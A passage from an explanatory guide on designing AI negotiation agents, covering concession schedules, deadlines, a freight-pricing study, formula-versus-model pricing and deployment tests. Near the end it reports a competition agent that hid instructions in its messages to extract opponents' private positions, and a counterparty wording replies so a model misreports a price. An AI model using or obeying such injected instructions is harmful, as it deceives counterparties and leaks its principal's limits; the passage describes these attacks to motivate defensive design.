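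Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) repeated the comparison more thoroughly. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude about their tastes for about five minutes, and sent an agent to trade for something they would like better. Anthropic then re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. Again, the choice of model affected the results more than the instructions did. The agents' limited knowledge of their users held the market back most. When an agent had to judge which of two books its user would prefer, it was right 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

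Other evidence suggests that some instructions matter a great deal. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) held a competition in which people wrote prompts for negotiating agents. According to MIT Sloan, entrants came from more than 40 countries, and their agents met in a round-robin tournament of more than 180,000 negotiations. In Shah and colleagues' summary of the results, agents that came across as warm reached more agreements and were better at creating joint gains when several issues were at stake.

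Numerical instructions can have a larger effect than instructions about style. Of the factors Liang and Xu varied in their supply negotiations, the discount factors in the prompts explained 90 per cent of the variation in how the parties divided the gain. Some of this effect may have come from how the opponent responded, because each agent knew the other's discount factor. A firm that loses little by waiting can tell its agent that it loses a lot, or the reverse. Liang and Xu found that choosing the stated discount factor well raised a firm's real profit, but the best choice depended on the model and on whether the firm was buying or selling.

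## How should an agent concede when rounds or computing time are short?

Before choosing a concession strategy, a designer should work out how many offers will fit into the available time. If each offer takes 100 milliseconds to choose, send and read, one minute allows 600 offers, or 300 from each side.

That is plenty for a negotiation over price alone, such as the desk's 41 whole-dollar prices. With several issues, whether it is enough depends on how much the parties' interests conflict. The table shows estimates of how long two MiCRO agents would take if each worked down its own list of deals at this pace. Real rankings usually fall between the two extremes.

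| Possible deals | If the two rankings are unrelated | If they are exact opposites |
|---|---|---|
| 625 | 4 seconds | 63 seconds |
| 390,625 | 2 minutes | 11 hours |
| 2,825,761 | 5 minutes | More than 3 days |

An agent can rank its deals before the negotiation starts, which leaves more time for offers. Preparation also seems to help language models. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that NegoMate, the overall winner of a prompt-writing competition run by MIT researchers, reasoned through a plan before each of its nearly 400 negotiations.

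### Searching less of the space

An agent that cannot search every possible deal can start from one workable agreement and improve it in small steps. *A Multi-Agent Consensus Protocol for Stable Software Remodularization* does this for Xwork, a Java framework with 113 modules. One agent's goal is cohesion, which means grouping closely connected modules together. The other's goal is stability, which means keeping the grouping from the previous release so that developers need not relearn it. The stability agent makes all the proposals, each time choosing the single-module move that gives up the least stability per unit of cohesion gained. It never lets stability fall below a minimum set by the software's architect.

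The full run of six steps would take about seven seconds, at 1.24 seconds a step. With a stricter floor, the program stopped after three steps. The last three steps of the full run raised cohesion by only about 1 per cent but caused half of the loss in stability, so a shorter time limit would have done little harm here. A second system with 120 modules took 1.02 seconds a step.

The paper's proof doesn't establish its claim that the Xwork negotiation can take at most 1,017 steps, because it counts only the groupings that a single move can produce. The negotiation must still end, since every step raises cohesion and the number of groupings is finite. But because the step limit is unproven, a designer should set a separate time limit. Stopping early is safe because every intermediate grouping respects the floor.

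Agents can also save time by telling each other what they could never accept. Vente, Kimmig and colleagues (2020), in *Increasing negotiation performance at the edge of the network*, designed a protocol for low-power devices in which an agent can attach such a constraint to an offer. In their example, two drones plan to patrol the same sector. One suggests that the other take the higher, neighbouring sector. If the second drone replies that it lacks the power to climb, the first won't waste messages on proposals that would send it there.

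The researchers simulated negotiations over five issues with five options each, or 3,125 possible deals. A constraint that rules out one option removes a fifth of them. If the two agents' constraints together rule out every option on an issue, no deal is possible and the agents can stop. Stating constraints saved 75 messages on average, but the median saving was only eight, so most of the saving came from a minority of long negotiations. When both agents worked down their lists from best to worst, stating constraints left the value of 82 per cent of the results unchanged, improved 15 per cent and worsened 3 per cent.

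These figures probably overstate the usual saving, because the researchers deliberately made each agent unable to accept the options its opponent liked most. The simulated agents were also honest, but someone buying a desk could falsely claim that any price above $50 is unacceptable, and the seller couldn't check.

### Finishing before the deadline

A time-based schedule reaches its target exactly at the deadline, which is too late if the other side still has to receive the offer and reply. Suppose the desk's talks last one minute and the buyer can accept an offer only if the seller sends it at least three seconds before the end. The seller plans to come down from $80 to $40. On the even schedule, the lowest price it can offer in time is $42. An agent that concedes late has to be more careful about delay. On the Boulware schedule with γ = 1/5, the lowest price is $49.05, so the seller loses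 every buyer with a limit between $40 and $49.05, nearly a quarter of the range.

An agent can avoid this problem by subtracting the time for a reply from the deadline before it calculates the schedule. In this example, the seller should plan to reach the target after 57 seconds.

The allowance for message delay should cover slow messages, because one based on the average would be too short for many messages. In *LLM-X*, Lorenzoni, Alencar and Cowan (2026) measured delays in a messaging system for negotiating agents. In two-minute tests with 12 agents, messages took 5 to 7 milliseconds on average, but about one in 20 took longer than 8 to 11 milliseconds. These agents were simple scripts, whereas a language model also needs time to write its messages. If writing each message takes five seconds, one minute allows only 12 messages in total, and the delay in sending them hardly matters.

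Language models also track time poorly. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), pairs of GPT-5.1 agents negotiated against a real clock. They reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations when told only the total time at the start, and in 97 when also told the remaining time at every turn. The conversations were about equally long in both conditions, and the offers were of similar quality. Even with reminders, about two-thirds of the negotiations failed, so the software around the model should track the time and trigger the final offer.

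### Choosing a step size

Large steps save time and computation by reducing the number of rounds, but they raise the risk of breakdown at the last step. The following rule balances these two effects for the desk. It is an illustration based on the last-step game described earlier, and nobody has tested it in practice.

Let *G* be the gap between the opening prices, *s* the step size and *c* the joint cost of a round to both parties. If both concede *s* in every round, they need *G*/(2*s*) rounds. The expected loss from breakdown is *s*²/(2*h*), where *h* is each party's gain at the midpoint. The total cost is

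*cG*/(2*s*) + *s*²/(2*h*)

A slightly larger step saves *cG*/(2*s*²) in waiting per extra dollar and adds *s*/*h* in breakdown risk. The total is smallest when these are equal, which gives

*s*³ = *cGh*/2

For the desk, *G* is $40 and *h* is $20, so *s*³ = 400*c*.

| Joint cost of a round | Best step | Rounds | Cost of waiting | Expected loss from breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cents | $2 | 10 | $0.20 | $0.10 |
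| 16 cents | $4 | 5 | $0.80 | $0.40 |

Because the formula uses a cube root, the best step doubles only when a round becomes eight times as expensive. A rough estimate of the cost is therefore good enough. If a round costs 16 cents and the designer assumes 8 cents, the formula gives a step of $3.17, and the total cost is only about 5 per cent above the minimum.

A limit on the number of rounds can matter more than the cost of each round. With at most five rounds, the parties need steps of at least $4 to close the gap, however little each round costs. At 2 cents a round, the limit raises their expected loss from 30 to 50 cents.

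The rule assumes that the parties know each other's limits, gain equally at the midpoint, take equal steps and end with the two remaining prices tied. It applies only to monotonic concession, not to alternating offers. It also minimises the parties' joint loss, while a selfish seller would also care about who bears it. A seller who doesn't know the buyer's limit should instead space a fixed number of prices evenly. When the parties are negotiating several issues, the choice of what to concede may matter more than the size of the step.

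### When the target moves during the talks

Some agents must revise their plans partway through a negotiation. A freight broker, for example, pays trucking companies to move loads. The broker's pricing software sets a minimum, target and maximum rate for each load, and may change the target if fuel prices jump. The broker opens near the minimum and raises its offers towards the target. The maximum, which is its reservation value, stays fixed.

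In *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026) start from the usual time-based formula but let the target determine the concession speed, γ, which is 3 divided by the percentage gap between the minimum and the target. A gap of 1 per cent gives γ = 3, so the broker concedes early to secure the load. A gap of 12 per cent gives γ = 1/4, so the broker holds out for a better rate.

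A change of target can make the formula produce an offer below the broker's previous one. Suppose the minimum is $2,000, the target is $2,060 and there are ten rounds. The gap is 3 per cent, so the broker concedes evenly and offers $2,024 in the fourth round. The target then rises to $2,240. The broker can now pay more, but the formula switches to a Boulware schedule, which gives only $2,015 in the fifth round. The monotonic concession protocol forbids such a retraction, and a carrier may take it as bad faith.

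Anchor-and-Resume finds the point on the new schedule that matches the broker's last offer and continues from there. The new schedule passes that offer, $2,024, between its fifth and sixth rounds. The method picks the sixth, so the next offer cannot be lower than the last.

| Round | New formula alone | Anchor-and-Resume |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (before the change) | $2,024 | $2,024 |
| 5 | $2,015 | $2,031 |
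| 6 | $2,031 | $2,058 |
| 7 | $2,058 | $2,098 |
| 8 | $2,098 | $2,157 |
| 9 | $2,157 | $2,240 |
| 10 | $2,240 | $2,240 |

If the target falls below an offer the broker has already made, the broker repeats that offer. The proof that offers never fall uses only the last offer and the new schedule, so it holds however many times the schedule changes.

The broker could also prevent retractions more simply, by offering the higher of its last offer and the formula's new one. In this example, it would repeat $2,024 once and then make the same offers as Anchor-and-Resume one round later. The paper doesn't test this rule.

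Nguyen and colleagues compared their method with four others in 105,000 simulated negotiations against five kinds of scripted carrier. The target changed once in every negotiation. Savings are the broker's share of the range between the minimum and maximum rates when it made a deal. The last column multiplies savings by the deal rate, so a failed negotiation counts as zero.

| Broker's strategy | Deals | Savings | Retractions per negotiation | Average share kept |
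|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boulware (γ = 0.6) | 66.0% | 72.2% | 0.074 | 47.7% |
| Even (γ = 1) | 68.4% | 69.1% | 0.165 | 47.3% |
| Conceder (γ = 2) | 72.3% | 63.6% | 0.262 | 46.0% |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 66.5% | 69.5% | 0 | 46.2% |
| Anchor-and-Resume | 65.1% | 69.0% | 0 | 44.9% |

The new method made no retractions, as the proof guarantees, but it had the lowest deal rate and average share. When the price range was wide, it saved more per deal than the fixed schedules, but the fixed Boulware schedule still kept a larger average share, about 48 per cent against 46, because it closed more deals. The paper describes the method's 68.4 per cent deal rate on narrow ranges as the highest of any strategy, but the conceder's rate was 72.3 per cent overall and hardly varied with the range.

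The comparison may be unfair to Anchor-and-Resume because the scripted carriers had no rule for walking out after a retraction, so the other strategies were not penalized for retracting offers. A broker whose carriers do walk out might find the guarantee worth the lost deals. But the loads were synthetic, so the study doesn't show how real carriers would react.

Keeping to earlier offers also has a drawback when the target falls. In 3.2 per cent of the negotiations, the broker had already gone past its new target and had to hold its offer. Only 30 per cent of those negotiations ended in a deal. The problem arose mostly with loads that left little room to bargain, and it affected 23 per cent of negotiations when the range was 1 per cent.

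### Should a formula or a language model set the price?

Nguyen and colleagues recommend using a formula to set every price and a language model only to put that price into words. They compared their formula with GPT-OSS 20B, a small language model that chose its own offers and wrote its own messages.

| | Formula | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Deals | 64.4% | 69.6% |
| Savings | 69.0% | 64.2% |
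| Average share kept | 44% | 45% |
| Retractions per negotiation | 0 | 2.64 |

The formula saved more per deal, and the difference in deal rates was not statistically significant. The researchers deliberately did not tell the model to avoid retractions, so adding that instruction might have reduced them.

The model closed 33 per cent of deals with the toughest carriers, the "hardliners", compared with the formula's 4 per cent. This may be mostly because of the limits on their offers rather than the model's use of language. The formula never offers more than the target, which the researchers had initially set halfway up the range, but the hardliners walked out after eight rounds unless the offer reached 60 per cent of the way up. The model's instructions allowed it to exceed the target. A designer could let the formula do the same in the last few rounds.

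A formula has practical advantages even when it earns no more. It always gives the same price in the same circumstances, so a firm can audit its decisions. The firm can also change language models without changing its prices. It can use a cheaper model too, because the model only has to write messages, which is easier than planning a negotiation.

Separating the two jobs also protects private information. According to PYMNTS, a successful agent in the MIT competition, Inject+Voss, tricked its opponents into revealing their private positions by hiding instructions in its messages. If a model only has to write "We can offer $2,031", the target and maximum can be left out of its prompt, so it cannot reveal them.

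The protection is incomplete if a language model also reads the replies. A carrier that asks for $2,300 could word its message so that the model reports $2,030, and the formula would accept the offer based on the wrong price. A separate command for making offers, like the one in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, avoids this problem.

Nguyen and colleagues also ran 6,750 negotiations in which language models played the carriers. Their formula reached a deal in 75.8 per cent of them, more than against scripted carriers, mainly because models playing tough carriers were less stubborn than the scripts. The broker sent template messages, so the experiment doesn't show whether messages written by a model would have helped or hurt.

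The evidence favours a formula for negotiating a single price with a known limit. That evidence is weaker for negotiations over several issues, where an agent has to discover what the other side values. A language model can do this by asking. The model could then suggest which terms to trade, while ordinary software calculates what each package is worth.

### Tests before deployment

An agent's average result can hide serious weaknesses, so a designer should test it against opponents chosen to expose them. Five tests cover most of the failures described so far.

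| Test | What the designer does | Signs of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Runs two copies against each other, with each side starting half the time | The copies miss possible deals, or the price depends on who starts |
| Hard-liner | Uses an opponent that never changes its offer | The agent refuses a good final offer or accepts a losing one |
| Staller | Uses an opponent that repeats itself, or sends useless offers, until near the end | The staller gets a better price than a steady opponent |
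| Changed deadline | Cuts the time during the talks and delays some messages | The agent's best offer arrives too late |
| Limit check | Sends offers just below the limit, misleading messages and sudden changes of limit | The agent accepts any deal below its limit |

The designer should test the agent against itself with many combinations of limits, including some that leave no room for a deal. An agent that succeeds in these tests can still fail against other opponents, as MiCRO has against those that make few new offers.

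A hard-liner should sometimes insist on a price the other side can accept. Suppose a seller will accept no less than $40 and has no other offer. If the buyer keeps repeating $50, the seller should usually accept before time runs out. If the buyer keeps repeating $35, the seller should let the talks fail, because that price is below its limit.

In the freight simulations, a carrier gained by stalling. One scripted carrier conceded steadily, while another barely moved until after the seventh of ten rounds. Against Anchor-and-Resume, the steady carrier kept 19 per cent of the price range and the staller 33 per cent, a gap the deal rate does not show because both carriers reached a deal every time. Against generous tit-for-tat, the shares were 15 and 39 per cent.

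Small tests can mislead. With 225 negotiations, Nguyen and colleagues could measure their formula's deal rate only to within about 6 percentage points, so they could not tell whether it closed fewer deals than the language model. With 21,000 negotiations, the margin was 0.6 points.

Detecting rare failures takes even more tests. If an agent never accepts a losing deal in 300 negotiations, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, or up to 100 losing contracts a year for a firm that makes 10,000 deals. A fixed check in the software, separate from the negotiating strategy, should therefore enforce the limit. The designer should also count how often the check blocks a deal, because frequent blocks mean that the strategy is faulty.

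### Commercial use

Large companies already let software negotiate with their suppliers. PYMNTS reported in July 2026 that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone were using AI negotiators at scale to make binding contracts. According to Procurement Magazine (2026), Walmart uses Pactum's software to negotiate payment terms and price discounts.

Most of the published results come from Pactum itself, which has an interest in good ones. Pactum claims more than 50 large customers, with $55 billion of spending under management. It also claims that Honeywell has completed more than 2,500 autonomous negotiations and improved its payment terms by 10 per cent. Pactum's *Capture savings* reports that 82 per cent of suppliers in one Walmart campaign preferred the company's software to a human negotiator.

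An earlier Fox Business report, *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*, put that preference at about 75 per cent and said the software closed deals in days instead of weeks. It also repeated Pactum's claim that Walmart had negotiated with 2,000 suppliers simultaneously and saved 3 per cent on average.

None of these figures shows that the software concedes well. To judge a 3 per cent saving, we would need to know what a human buyer, or a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, would have obtained from the same suppliers. Pactum's account suggests that the alternative is often no negotiation, since the company offers to bargain with hundreds of small suppliers whose contracts no buyer has time to review. Even a simple concession rule could save money with these suppliers.

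These negotiations also have different constraints from those in the competitions. When a deal takes days, a few seconds of computing make no difference. The main constraint is the supplier's patience, which may run out after a handful of offers, so the company has little use for thousands of tiny concessions. It needs a sensible opening, a few well-spaced offers and firm limits, which Pactum says its customers set for its agents.
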